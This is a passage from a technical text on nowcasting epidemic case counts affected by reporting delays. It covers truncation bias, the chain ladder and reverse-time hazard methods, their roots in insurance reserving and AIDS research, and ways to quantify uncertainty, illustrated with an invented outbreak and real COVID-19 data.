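
All of this requires only published totals from successive versions of the data, such as New York City's daily files, not individual patient records. Even two versions give a rough estimate.

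On 10 June 2020, Spain's Carlos III Health Institute began publishing revised series of COVID-19 cases by onset date. A group at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona saved and compared successive versions. In *Análisis de los retrasos en la actualización de las series históricas*, Català, Alonso and colleagues (2020) compared the versions of 22 and 29 June to find out how many of the latest days were too incomplete to use.

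They started from the last day in the older version, 21 June, and worked backwards. At each step they added up the differences so far between the two versions and divided by the number of cases in the newer one. If this cumulative error reached 10% anywhere in the series, they discarded the last day and started again from the day before. They discarded seven days for Spain as a whole, and between four and seven in most regions. They concluded that analysts should ignore the last five to seven days when judging the current situation.

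The snapshots of days 6 and 7 show how the rule works on the invented outbreak. The count for day 6 rose from 96 cases to 168, an error of 43%. The count for day 5 rose from 144 to 184 (22%) and the count for day 4 from 162 to 180 (exactly 10%), so the rule discards all three days. The count for day 3 didn't change.

The example also shows that comparing two snapshots can overstate completeness. Day 5 appears to have been 78% complete on day 6 (144/184), but the newer snapshot is itself incomplete. The final count is 200, so day 5 was really 72% complete. With snapshots a week apart, the ratio of the two counts estimates π(z)/π(z + 7) instead of π(z), and it is too high whenever some cases take longer than z + 7 days to be reported. Català and colleagues chose a one-week gap because an earlier comparison had suggested a delay of four to seven days, and they expected the counts for 15 to 21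 June to be close to final by the 29th. If Spain had a long tail of slow reports like Italy's, where a tenth of cases typically took about two weeks or more, the true 90% lag was longer than their figure.

Català and colleagues had made that earlier comparison in a report of the same title on 17 June, using the versions of 11 and 16 June. It also gave seven unreliable days for Spain, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the version of 11 June stopped at 7 June, four days before publication, while the version of 22 June stopped only one day before. Spain's last reliable onset date was 11 days old at publication in the first comparison and 8 days old in the second. Catalonia's was 8 days old in the first and 7 in the second, even though its number of unreliable days rose from four to six.

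Part of the early result came from corrections to old records rather than slow reporting. Several regions were still reviewing and changing their counts for March, April and early May, which should have been settled by then. Comparing two snapshots can't distinguish a late report from a correction. By the end of June most regions had finished their reviews, but Madrid and Valencia were still making substantial changes. Five regions had more than seven unreliable days, and Català and colleagues marked those results as provisional. They had also warned that random noise could distort the figures where there were few cases. Asturias went from more than seven unreliable days in the first comparison to none in the second.

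Spain's dating rule lengthened the measured lag too. The institute dated cases without symptoms to six days before diagnosis, so they could not appear in the database until at least six days after their reference date. Suppose a quarter of the cases in the invented outbreak had no symptoms and entered the database on the day of diagnosis. The combined curve would be 30%, 52.5%, 67.5% and 75% complete on days 0 to 3, stay at 75% through day 5, and jump to 100% on day 6. The 90% lag would be six days instead of two, even though reporting was no slower. More screening of healthy contacts would raise the share of such cases and make the lag appear to grow.

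The choice of reference date has a similar effect on the other cases. Català and colleagues estimated that if diagnosis came two to four days after the first symptoms, a series by diagnosis date would have two to four fewer unreliable days than a series by onset date. A lag measured on one country's onset curve is therefore of little use for estimating the lag in another country's curve by diagnosis date.

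### Fitting a smooth curve: Lombardy in early 2020

Averaging complete curves does not work in the first weeks of an outbreak. Lombardy confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 February 2020, and Cereda and colleagues analysed the data available on 8 March, 17 days later. With a 30-day horizon, they would have had no complete curves to average.

They compared successive versions of the region's patient list to find how long each case had taken to appear, then fitted a gamma distribution to the delays. A gamma distribution is a lopsided curve with a short rise and a long tail, defined by a shape and a rate. The best fit had a shape of 1.88 and a rate of 0.26 per day, with a mean delay of 7.3 days from onset to report. On average, 3.6 of those days came after the laboratory result.

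Two parameters are much easier to estimate from a few weeks of data than thirty separate shares. But the fitted curve is smooth, so it can't follow irregular features such as a jump on the sixth day caused by a dating rule, or a count that falls when staff remove duplicates. In Lombardy the fit agreed fairly well with the raw delays. Cereda and colleagues found from the raw cumulative curve that a date's count took about two weeks to become 90% complete, and the fitted parameters imply about 14 days.

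The description of the fit mentions no correction for truncation, and the raw curve is not corrected for it. Long delays were under-represented, especially because recent onsets made up a large part of a fast-growing outbreak.

In the invented outbreak, today's snapshot contains 1,022 cases, of which 520 had a delay of zero days, 299 of one day, 149 of two and 54 of three. Ignoring truncation would give a same-day share of 51% instead of 40%. The nowcast for day 7, which has 120 cases in the snapshot, would then be about 236 instead of 300.

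A fit can allow for truncation by comparing each delay only with the delays that were possible for that case. If f(z) is the probability of a delay of z days and F is the cumulative probability, a case with onset on day t contributes f(z)/F(D − t) to the likelihood instead of f(z). For a day 6 case that arrived on day 7, this is 30% divided by 70%, or 43%. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* reviews methods for this problem and applies some of them to the time from onset to death in 304 people who had died of COVID-19 in the UK by early April 2020. Most of them had fallen ill in the second half of March, so the data did not yet include people who fell ill in the same weeks but died later.

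The size of the error in Lombardy is hard to establish. When cases grow steadily at rate r per day, truncation leaves the shape parameter of a gamma distribution unchanged but adds r to its rate parameter. If Lombardy's cases had doubled every week throughout (r = 0.10), the fitted rate parameter of 0.26 would correspond to a true value of 0.16. The mean delay would then be nearly 12 days, and 90% completeness would take about 23 days. Real growth was less regular, and Cereda and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 2.6 days during a brief early phase.

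Other features of the data pushed the estimate in the opposite direction. People who fell ill before 20 February had unusually long delays because they had to wait for testing to begin. Delays also shortened with successive updates of the list, so a single delay distribution for the whole period may have overstated the delays for the newest cases.

Later data allow a partial check of the fitted curve. The March list contained 388 cases with onset up to 19 February, at least 18 days earlier, and by the curve about 95% of such cases should already have been included. *The early phase of the COVID-19 epidemic in Lombardy, Italy* (Cereda, Manica and colleagues, 2021) used a July 2020 version of the database, which had 527 cases for the same period, so the March count was about 74% complete. Slow reporting may not explain the whole gap, because 2,105 cases on the March list had no onset date and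 some may have gained one later. But a consolidation function has to include those late additions too, and by that measure waiting two weeks was not long enough.

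## Using onset dates that are still incomplete

An analyst who averages only complete curves ignores the newest onset dates, which provide the latest evidence on how fast reports are coming in.

The rows for those dates already contain some counts. In today's snapshot of the invented outbreak, day 5 is missing only the cases reported three days after onset, and day 6 already shows how many cases were reported the same day and how many a day later. These counts are hard to use without distorting the curve.

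### Why tabulating every delay so far goes wrong

Counting the delays of all 1,022 cases in the snapshot ignores truncation, so the cumulative shares come out too high, at 0.509, 0.801 and 0.947 instead of about 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Dividing by them gives nowcasts of 194, 210 and 236 for days 5 to 7, compared with final counts of 200, 240 and 300. The error is largest on the last day, so the outbreak also appears to be slowing, with cases rising by 21% between day 5 and day 7 instead of 50%.

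The shares are wrong because the columns don't cover the same days. Seven onset days have same-day reports, but only four have reports with a three-day delay. Day 7, for example, adds 120 cases to the first column and none to the others. The shares therefore make reporting look faster than it is.

Growth makes the bias worse, because the most recent rows, which can only show short delays, are then the largest. Suppose exactly 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of each day's cases are reported after zero, one, two and three days. If the final counts rise from 100 to 300 over seven days, as in the example, the shortcut gives a same-day share of 51%. If every day has the same number of cases, it gives 47%. If the example's counts are reversed, so that they fall from 300 to 100, it gives 44%. A decline lessens the bias but can't reverse it, because short delays can always be observed for more onset days than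 long ones.

Adding more history solves the problem only if the outbreak isn't growing. With 70 days of equal case counts, the shortcut gives 41%, because only three of the 70 rows are incomplete. In an outbreak that grows by 20% a day, the figure stays at about 47% however many weeks of data the analyst adds, because the last few days always contain the same large share of the total.

Truncation also biases estimates of other delays. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, by Charniga, Park and colleagues, cites an analysis of the incubation period of COVID-19 in early 2020. Correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean from 3.49 to 4.69 days, and the quarantine estimated to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, ignoring truncation can make the estimated mean delay up to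 50% too short.

Grouping cases by report date also biases the delays. Of the 250 reports that arrived on day 7, 120 (48%) had no delay, which is again too many. In the declining version of the outbreak, 40 of the last day's 124 reports (32%) would have no delay, so delays would look too long. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias. They recommend grouping cases by the earlier event, here onset, and correcting for truncation. Early in an outbreak, correcting for both biases at once makes the estimated delays too long.

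### Comparing each delay only with shorter ones

The chain ladder avoids the bias by comparing two columns only over the days that have had time to fill both. For a delay of one day, those are days 1 to 6. They contain 299 cases that took one day and 400 that took none, a ratio of 0.7475. In general,

r_d = (cases with a delay of exactly d) / (cases with a shorter delay)

with both numbers taken from the rows old enough to include delay d.

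| Delay d | Rows used | Cases at delay d | Cases reported earlier | r_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days 1–6 | 299 | 400 | 0.7475 |
| 2 | Days 1–5 | 149 | 531 | 0.2806 |
| 3 | Days 1–4 | 54 | 496 | 0.1089 |

If every case has the same delay probabilities, r_d estimates p(d)/π(d − 1). The share reported by day d is the share reported by the day before plus p(d), so

π(d) = π(d − 1) + p(d) = π(d − 1) × (1 + r_d)

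and therefore

π(d − 1) = π(d) / (1 + r_d)

The horizon supplies the starting point, because π(H) = 1 by definition. Working back from there in the example:

- π(2) = 1 / 1.1089 = 0.902
- π(1) = 0.902 / 1.2806 = 0.704
- π(0) = 0.704 / 1.7475 = 0.403

The nowcast for day 7 is 120/0.403, or 298.

Actuaries usually run the same calculation forwards. They call 1 + r_d a development factor and multiply the latest count by each factor in turn. Day 7's 120 cases grow to an estimated 210 after one day, 269 after two and 298 after three. The true figures are 210, 270 and 300.

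| | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In today's snapshot | 184 | 168 | 120 |
| Nowcast from all delays so far | 194 | 210 | 236 |
| Nowcast from the chain ladder | 204 | 239 | 298 |
| Final count | 200 | 240 | 300 |

Pooling the four complete rows gave almost the same curve (0.400, 0.704, 0.902) and a day 7 nowcast of exactly 300, so the incomplete rows bring no visible gain in this example. But they add more recent data and make the sample larger. The first ratio now uses 400 same-day reports instead of 220, and the latest are from yesterday instead of three days ago.

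The difference is larger when longer delays are allowed for. Harris estimated New York City's reporting delays, up to a maximum of 21 days, from tests taken between 15 August and 26 September 2020. Only the 22 dates up to 5 September were complete, but his method also uses incomplete dates, so it could use all 43. He found that 4.1% of cases appeared in the city's file on the day of the test and 87% within five days. After five days, the file had 456 cases for 21 September, which implied a total of about 524. By 7 November it had 513 for that date.

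Estimates for the longest delays are the least reliable because they have the fewest rows. On day 4 of the invented outbreak, an analyst could already have used the chain ladder to estimate 171 cases for that day, against a final count of 180. But r_3 would have depended entirely on the ten slowest cases from day 1. Since the calculation starts at the longest delay, an error there affects every share. If 20 slow cases had turned up instead of ten, all the nowcasts would have been 10% higher. A longer window of past dates reduces this risk but relies on older data.

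### Reading the delays in reverse

Each ratio can also be written as a probability. The reverse-time hazard, g(d), is the chance that a delay is exactly d days, given that it is at most d:

g(d) = p(d) / π(d)

To estimate it, the analyst divides the cases with delay d by all the cases with delay d or less, using the same rows as before. For one day this is 299/699, or 0.428. For two days it is 149/680, or 0.219, and for three days 54/550, or 0.098. Multiplying the complements gives the curve:

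π(0) = (1 − 0.428) × (1 − 0.219) × (1 − 0.098) = 0.403

The two versions are the same calculation, since g(d) = r_d / (1 + r_d).

An ordinary hazard is the chance that a report arrives on day d, given that it hasn't arrived before. Estimating it requires the number of cases not yet reported, which is unknown during an outbreak. Estimating the reverse-time hazard requires only the cases reported by day d, which are all in the database.

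Conditioning on "at most d" also removes the truncation bias. Among the day 6 cases in the day 7 snapshot, 43% should have a delay of one day, as calculated earlier. The same is true of day 1 cases reported within one day, because truncation removes the longer delays without changing the proportions among the shorter ones. The outbreak's growth doesn't bias the estimate either. If ten times as many people had fallen ill on day 6, the numerator and denominator of that day's fraction would both be about ten times larger.

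Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988) used this reversal in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* to study the time between a contaminated transfusion and AIDS. When time runs backwards, right truncation becomes left truncation, which statisticians already knew how to handle. A mortality study has left truncation if some people join at 60, because they provide evidence only about death rates after that age. Similarly, a case from day 6 provides evidence only about delays of zero and one day.

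The link with mortality tables is exact. Pittarello, Hiabu and Villegas (2023), in *Replicating and extending chain-ladder*, divide the cases at delay d by the cases with shorter delays plus half of those at delay d, much as demographers divide deaths by the average number of people alive during the year. For a delay of one day, the rate in the example is 299/(400 + 149.5), or 0.544. The demographers' formula for turning a death rate into a survival probability then gives (2 − 0.544)/(2 + 0.544) = 0.572, which is one minus the reverse-time hazard of 0.428.

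### The assumption that remains

The chain ladder assumes that all the rows have the same delay distribution, but it makes no assumption about how the outbreak grows. baselinenowcast, which uses the method, assumes that the ratios in the filled part of the triangle also hold in the empty part.

Day 7, the most recent row, has only same-day reports and no later ones to compare them with, so it contributes to none of the three ratios and can't show a change in reporting speed. Using incomplete rows therefore doesn't protect against a sudden change like the new electronic system described earlier, because a higher same-day count could come from either more patients or faster reporting.

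Reports can also arrive in a burst that affects many onset dates at once. Midthune, Fay and colleagues, in *Modeling Reporting Delays and Reporting Corrections in Cancer Registry Data*, analysed melanoma among white patients in nine American cancer registries. In 1995 the registries added 1,728 cases to earlier diagnosis years, compared with 538 in 1994 and 395 in 1996. Patients diagnosed in 1992 account for 456 of the additions, nearly twice as many as any other diagnosis year gained the same length of time after diagnosis. With the chain ladder, this burst would make melanoma reports look slower than they usually are and raise the estimates for later years. Midthune and colleagues instead gave each reporting year its own random effect.

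An analyst can reduce the error caused by changing delays by using only recent data. In New York, delays lengthened from March to June 2020 and then began to shorten. Harris used six weeks in which they seemed stable, and including earlier data did not change his results much.

### Why the ratios are maximum likelihood estimates

The chain ladder looks like a piece of bookkeeping, but it is also the best-fitting solution of a simple statistical model. Suppose the number of cases with onset on day t and delay d follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean

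λ_t × p(d)

where λ_t is the expected final count for day t. Maximum likelihood chooses the values of λ_t and p(d) that make the observed triangle most probable. Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay*, give the conditions for this. In the filled part of the triangle, the fitted numbers must have the same row totals and column totals as the real ones.

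The chain ladder estimates meet both conditions. In the example, the three nowcasts and the four complete counts add up to 1,290, and 40.3% of 1,290 is 520, the actual total for delay 0. For a delay of one day, the fitted share is 30.1%, and 30.1% of the estimated 993 cases on days 1 to 6 is 299, again the actual total. The shortcut fails this test because its nowcasts bring the seven-day total to 1,190, and 50.9% of that is 605 same-day reports, 85 more than the database contains.

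A second model, the multinomial, takes the number of cases reported so far for each onset date as given and describes only how they divide among the possible delays. A case from day t has a delay of d with probability p(d)/π(D − t). Verbelen and colleagues show that the Poisson likelihood is the product of this multinomial likelihood and a likelihood for the row totals. Because each day has its own λ_t, the Poisson model can match any row total whatever the delays are. All the information about delays is therefore in the multinomial part, and both models give the same curve.

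The estimated curve therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that case counts follow a Poisson distribution, although its stated uncertainty does. This matters because epidemic counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution implies. The two models also give different results if the analyst assumes that the epidemic curve is smooth, because the row totals then contain information about delays. Bayesian models use this information.

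### From insurance claims to AIDS

The problem came from insurance, where at the end of a year an insurer has to set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. A reserve that is too small or too large distorts the company's results and can attract regulators' attention, as Jewell explains in *Predicting IBNYR Events and Delays*. Actuaries arrange past claims by accident year and delay in a run-off triangle, which has the same layout as a reporting triangle.

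For a long time, the chain ladder was a calculation with no statistical model. Hachemeister and Stanard used a Poisson version in 1975. In 1993 Mack published a version that assumes no particular distribution, and in 1998 Renshaw and Verrall showed that a regression model for counts, with one effect for each row and one for each column, underlies the method. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) replaces the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows more variation.

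Pittarello and colleagues repeat the objection that Mack's version treats later claims as if earlier ones had produced them. This is an odd way to describe an epidemic, because the cases reported on Tuesday and Wednesday both result from the number of people who fell ill, and Tuesday's reports don't produce Wednesday's.

Jewell also thought his field's solutions were often ingenious but explained little about how claims arise. He modelled accidents that happen at random and are reported to the insurer after a random delay. If the insurer knows how many claims have arrived but none of their dates, the data can't distinguish a high accident rate with slow reporting from a low rate with fast reporting, which is also the difficulty with day 7's row.

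Epidemiologists had the same problem with AIDS in the 1980s, when case reports often took months or years to arrive. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) modeled infections as a Poisson process and assumed that the delay from infection to illness did not depend on the date of infection. From this they derived a likelihood and simple estimates that did not assume a particular shape for the delay distribution. The same mathematics applies to the delay from diagnosis to report.

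In 1990, Harris published a method for reporting delays that starts from the faulty shortcut and repeatedly corrects it. The first step uses the naive shares to estimate the final count for each day. The second step divides the number of cases at each delay by the estimated number of cases from the days on which that delay was observable, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The analyst repeats both steps with the new shares until the figures stop changing. In the invented outbreak, the nowcast for day 7 goes from 236 to 288, then 296, and settles at 298, the same as the chain ladder's result. This procedure is an EM algorithm. It is slower than the chain ladder, but it also works for models that have no direct formula, including those that estimate incidence and delays together.

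*The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (Brookmeyer and Liao, 1990) made it possible to compare reporting delays between groups of patients using ordinary regression software. The Poisson regression had a closed-form solution, so it needed no repeated fitting. Among American AIDS cases, delays were shortest in the Northeast and longest in the South. A single national curve would therefore have made recent counts too low in some regions and too high in others. Reports were also slower for children and for people infected by transfusions. Delays were growing longer over time, mainly because of the Northeast.

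Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, based such comparisons on the reverse-time hazard. In continuous time, if one region's hazard is always twice another's, its consolidation function is the square of the other's. If the second region's shares at three delays are 40%, 70% and 90%, the first region's are 16%, 49% and 81%. The ratio of the hazards therefore describes how much slower a region is at every delay.

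Lawless combined these steps in 1994, in a procedure that Höhle and an der Heiden restate in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*. The analyst takes a moving window of recent dates, estimates the reverse-time hazard for each delay, multiplies the complements to get the curve, and divides each recent count by the share of cases expected to have been reported so far. Lawless also derived a prediction interval for the final count. He allowed the delay probabilities to vary at random from one date to the next, as they do when a laboratory sends its results in batches. If they were held fixed, the estimate for a large outbreak would seem to have almost no uncertainty. The Italian variant described earlier drops the incomplete rows.

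Later researchers adapted the approach to other kinds of surveillance. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) extends the chain ladder to severe respiratory illness in Brazil, letting delays differ between regions but estimating each region's delays partly from the others' data. Midthune and colleagues allowed for cases being removed from a registry, which a reverse-time hazard can't represent because a probability is never negative. In their model, each registered case has some chance of deletion every year. If that chance is zero, the model reduces to the one Harris published in 1990.

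Their registries also show that the curve can differ considerably between diseases, even when the same staff record them. They estimated that more than 99% of lung cancers reach the registries within four years of diagnosis, compared with 86% of melanomas, partly because doctors diagnose more melanomas outside hospitals. Reporting delay has still distorted lung cancer trends. In 1986 researchers reported that lung cancer among white American men had fallen by 4% between 1982 and 1983, which seemed to be the start of a long-awaited decline. Most of the fall was due to reporting delay, and the rate stayed roughly flat until 1990.

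## From the curve to a nowcast, and how uncertain it is

To turn the curve into a nowcast, an analyst divides each recent count by the share of cases that should have arrived by now:

nowcast for day t = C_D(t) / π(D − t)

In the invented outbreak, the pooled curve from the four complete days gives these results on day 7:

| | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in today's snapshot | 184 | 168 | 120 |
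| Estimated share reported | 90.2% | 70.4% | 40.0% |
| Nowcast | 204 | 239 | 300 |
| Final count | 200 | 240 | 300 |

The nowcasts rise by almost half over the three days, while the raw counts fall. The nowcast for day 7 is exactly right only because the share of that day's cases reported so far happened to match the 40% average. Reporting for day 5 was slightly faster than usual (92% complete), so the nowcast is 4 cases too high.

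The curve also predicts when the missing cases will be reported. Johnson and colleagues multiply each nowcast by the probability of each remaining delay. About 30% of day 7's cases, or 91, should be reported on day 8, along with 47 from day 6 and 20 from day 5. The total is 158, close to the true figure of 154, so the analyst would learn within a day that the nowcast was roughly right. *Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a toolbox for correcting reporting delays, uses a similar one-step prediction to help choose how many recent weeks of delays to average.

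### Chance in which cases arrive early

Suppose the curve is exactly right and each of a day's N cases independently has probability p of being in the database by now. Then the number reported so far, y, is binomial with N trials and probability p. The analyst knows y and p and wants to estimate N.

One way to get it is to start from a flat prior, which treats every possible final count (0, 1, 2 and so on) as equally likely before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then gives

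P(N = n | y) = (n choose y) × p^(y+1) × (1 − p)^(n−y)

for every n from y upwards. The documentation for baselinenowcast derives the mean of this distribution:

mean of N = (y + 1 − p) / p

The variance follows because the number of missing cases, N − y, has a negative binomial distribution. It behaves like the number of tails that come up before head number y + 1, when a coin lands heads with probability p. So

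variance of N = (y + 1)(1 − p) / p²

With the curve rounded to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the results for the last three days are:

| | Reported, y | Share, p | Mean | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 184 | 0.9 | 204.6 | 4.8 | 195–215 |
| Day 6 | 168 | 0.7 | 240.4 | 10 | 220–260 |
| Day 7 | 120 | 0.4 | 301.5 | 21 | 260–345 |

All three final counts fall inside their ranges. Even the bottom of the range for day 7 is far above the 180 cases for day 4, so chance alone can't explain the growth.

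The standard deviation, as a fraction of the nowcast, is roughly √((1 − p)/y), which is 7% for day 7. It would be 22% in an outbreak a tenth of the size, with 12 same-day reports.

The estimate for the newest day can be much worse than this. In a simulated outbreak from the nfidd course, 84 people fell ill on the last day. Of these, 4 were already in the database, where 2.3% were expected to be by then. Dividing 4 by that share gives 175 cases, about twice the true number, and each extra report would have added 44 to the estimate. The flat-prior formula gives a mean of about 218 with a standard deviation of 97. The mean exceeds 175 because the distribution has a long right tail, and simple division gives roughly its peak.

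### When nobody has been reported yet

If a day has no reports, dividing by the share of cases expected to have arrived by now gives a nowcast of zero, whether that share is 90% or 5%. A spread calculated from that nowcast is also zero, so the analyst would appear certain that nobody fell ill.

When y = 0, the flat-prior mean is (1 − p)/p, which is 0.1 cases at 90% completeness, 1.5 at 40% and 19 at 5%. The probability that the final count is zero equals p, so at 40% completeness there is a 60% chance that at least one case has yet to be reported. baselinenowcast uses the flat-prior mean for all its nowcasts, because for large counts it gives almost the same answer as dividing y by p.

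The formula can overestimate the total when an analyst adds up nowcasts of many small counts. Simple division is right on average, since days when it gives too much balance the days when it gives zero. The formula adds (1 − p)/p to the result of each division, so the excess grows with the number of nowcasts being summed. Suppose day 7's 120 reports came from 50 districts. A single nowcast for the whole country would be 301.5, but the 50 district nowcasts would add up to 375.

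The flat prior causes the excess because it gives 1,000 cases the same probability as five, even in a district that has never had more than ten. Models that smooth over time use counts from neighbouring days instead.

### Error in the curve itself

The calculations so far treat p as known. If the estimated share is too low, the nowcast is too high by the same factor, so an error of a given size matters most when few cases have arrived:

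| True share | Nowcast error if the curve is 0.05 too low | Nowcast error if the curve is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +100% | −33% |
| 40% | +14% | −11% |
| 70% | +8% | −7% |
| 90% | +6% | −5% |

When 10% of cases have been reported, a curve that is 5 percentage points too low doubles the nowcast. When 90% have been reported, the same error raises it by only 6%. If the curve in the first case is equally likely to be 5 points too low or too high, the nowcast will be a third too high on average, because underestimating the share raises the nowcast more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

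Actuaries treat the two kinds of error separately. Richman and Wüthrich (2026), in *A Note on the Generalized Cape Cod Reserving Method*, restate a formula from Mack that adds the square of the "process uncertainty", which comes from chance, to the square of the "parameter estimation error", which comes from not knowing the curve. In their example, chance contributes an error of 7.0% of the outstanding claims and the estimated curve contributes 3.1%, for a total of 7.7%. They note that chance is not the larger part in every dataset.

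The same calculation works for day 7. The average same-day share had a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and an error of that size changes a nowcast of 300 by about 13 cases. Combining this with the 21 cases from chance gives a standard deviation of √(21² + 13²), or about 25 cases.

In an outbreak 100 times larger, the error from the curve could exceed the error from chance. The standard deviation from chance would grow only tenfold, to about 210 in 30,000 cases. The error from the curve would grow in proportion to the count, to nearly 1,300, unless the extra cases also made the curve more precise. They may not help much if delays come in batches.

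Curve errors also don't cancel between days. Chance may make Monday's nowcast too high and Tuesday's too low, but a curve that is too low at long delays makes both too high. Mack's formula for the total over several years therefore includes an extra term for every pair of years whose predictions use the same estimated growth factors. Treating seven daily errors as independent would likewise make the range for a weekly total too narrow.

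### Why real errors are larger

For an outbreak of 30,000 cases a day with 40% reported so far, the binomial model gives a 95% range of about 1.4% either side of the nowcast. Real nowcasts are rarely that accurate, even when the curve is estimated from plenty of data.

The binomial model does not account for delays that come in batches. Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, explain that in a binomial model, or in the multinomial version that covers several delays at once, the expected share also fixes the spread. If far more cases than usual arrive early because reporting was fast that day, the model cannot represent this, so the extra cases raise its estimate of the outbreak's size and the nowcast is too high.

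To fix this, they let the share vary from day to day around its average, following a beta distribution. The count then has a beta-binomial distribution, with a separate parameter for the spread. Suppose the same-day share averages 40% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For a day with 300 cases, the standard deviation of the nowcast roughly doubles, from 21 to 43. For a day with 30,000 cases, it rises from about 210 to about 3,800, and the 95% range widens from 1.4% to about 25% either side of the nowcast.

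In *Correcting delayed reporting of COVID‐19 using the generalized‐Dirichlet‐multinomial method*, Stoner, Halliday and Economou (2022) say this extra variation is very common. They studied COVID-19 deaths in English hospitals, where some of the variation followed a weekly pattern. Many hospitals had fewer administrative staff at weekends, so the health service announced fewer deaths on Sundays and Mondays. In some weeks it announced about twice as many on Wednesday as on Monday.

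Using a separate curve for each weekday can allow for a weekly pattern, but not for other variation. In the East of England, the first two daily files to cover each date contained fewer deaths for 31 December 2020 than for 30 December, but the final total was higher for 31 December. Dividing both early counts by the same share would have put the two days in the wrong order. The analyst can't correct for such variation in advance and can only widen the range.

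Variation in the case counts also adds uncertainty. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that a negative binomial distribution worked better than a Poisson for the daily counts at each delay.

### Measuring the error from past nowcasts

An analyst can estimate a nowcast's uncertainty from the method's past errors, without modelling every source of error. To do this, baselinenowcast rebuilds past snapshots of the data, makes a nowcast from each, and compares the results with the cases reported later.

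The invented outbreak allows three such tests. The table below shows the pooled method applied to the newest onset day in the snapshots of days 4, 5 and 6, using only the onset days that were complete at the time.

| Snapshot | Same-day count | Nowcast then | Further cases expected by day 7 | Further cases that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 70 | 175 | 105 | 110 |
| Day 5 | 84 | 197 | 93 | 100 |
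| Day 6 | 96 | 237 | 71 | 72 |

Only the count for day 4 is final by day 7. For days 5 and 6, the comparison covers just the delays that have had time to occur. This lets the analyst use the most recent tests instead of waiting for complete counts.

The package then fits a negative binomial distribution to the later arrivals. If the nowcast predicts μ missing cases, the variance is

μ + μ²/φ

where a smaller φ means a larger spread. The package estimates a separate φ for each lag, because a nowcast for today is usually much less certain than one for last week. It can combine complete and partial comparisons because randomly removing some cases from a negative binomial count leaves φ unchanged.

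The binomial model with a flat prior leads to the same distribution, but it fixes φ at y + 1, which is 121 for day 7. Estimating φ from past errors instead makes it depend on how well the method has performed. If those errors gave a φ of 20, the standard deviation for day 7's 180 missing cases would be about 42 instead of 21. This φ also would not automatically grow with the outbreak, as y + 1 does, so the range for a large epidemic would not become far too narrow.

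To produce the final range, the package draws many possible numbers of missing cases from the fitted distribution and adds each to the number of cases reported so far. The nowcast can therefore never be lower than the reported count.

Past errors reflect everything that went wrong at the time, including batches of late reports, a poorly estimated curve and gradual changes in delay, but using them requires more history. By default, the package uses three times as many past dates as the horizon, half of them for past nowcasts. The three tests above would meet its minimum of two, but they are too few to estimate a spread with any confidence, and in this example they would suggest almost no error beyond ordinary chance.

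The fit also treats the past nowcasts as independent, although neighbouring ones share most of their data. More seriously, past errors are a guide only while reporting patterns stay the same. If every test comes from a period of steady reporting, the range will be too narrow when a laboratory falls behind.

Estimating the spread requires as much care as estimating the nowcast. When Johnson and colleagues checked their package against an earlier program for German COVID-19 hospital admissions, they found a bug that affected the earlier program's estimate of the spread. The corrected method's error score was 12% lower for the national figures and 9% lower for age groups, and its 95% ranges contained 96% of the final counts.

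For a weekly total, the package can measure past errors in the total itself, which accounts for errors shared across several days. Johnson and colleagues also suggest alternatives to the negative binomial, such as resampling the data or taking percentiles directly from past errors. Tariq and colleagues instead calculate their 95% limits from Lawless's formulas, which is quicker and doesn't need a series of past nowcasts but relies more on the model being right.

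### Dropping the least complete days

Some analysts nowcast only the days with enough reports. The 33% cutoff of the *nowcast* function would keep all three recent days in the invented outbreak. In the nfidd simulation, it would remove the last two days, which were 27% and 2.3% complete. This would remove the nowcast of 175, but also a fairly good nowcast of 74 for the day before, when the true count was 69.

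A cutoff matters more for this function than for most because the function returns a single number for each day, with no range. A reader who sees only "175" can't tell that the figure depends on four reports. According to the function's documentation, omitting the range falls short of best practice.

Completeness is a crude test of a nowcast's reliability because the size of the count matters too. Chance gives an error of about 0.8% when 10,000 cases have arrived at 30% completeness, but about 24% when only five have arrived at 70% completeness. Requiring a minimum completeness still protects against errors in the curve, which don't shrink as the count grows. If true completeness is 33% and the curve puts it at 28%, the nowcast is 18% too high, and the same 5-point gap causes rapidly larger errors at lower completeness.

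### Using the shares in a forecast

Beesley and colleagues compared several ways to use incomplete counts in a forecast. The simplest is rescaling, which replaces each recent count with its nowcast. The forecasting model then treats the 300 cases estimated for day 7 and the 100 counted for day 1 as equally certain.

Imputation avoids this by drawing several possible final counts for each recent day, making a forecast from each set and combining the results. For day 7, the draws would centre on about 300 with a standard deviation of about 21, almost the same as under the flat prior. A third method, the offset, leaves the count at 120 and includes the 40% share in the model's equation for the expected count. This works only for models that use the logarithm of the expected count, so it can't be used with standard models that track how many people are susceptible, infectious and recovered. The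 last option is to exclude the most recent weeks.

They tested these methods with two forecasting models on dengue in Puerto Rico and influenza-like illness in the United States. Without correction, the 95% ranges contained the final count only 2–60% of the time. For dengue, rescaling raised this to about 65% and imputation to nearly 90%. Rescaling was sometimes very unstable for dengue because the first weekly count included only about 5% of cases, so each additional report raised the estimate by 20 cases.

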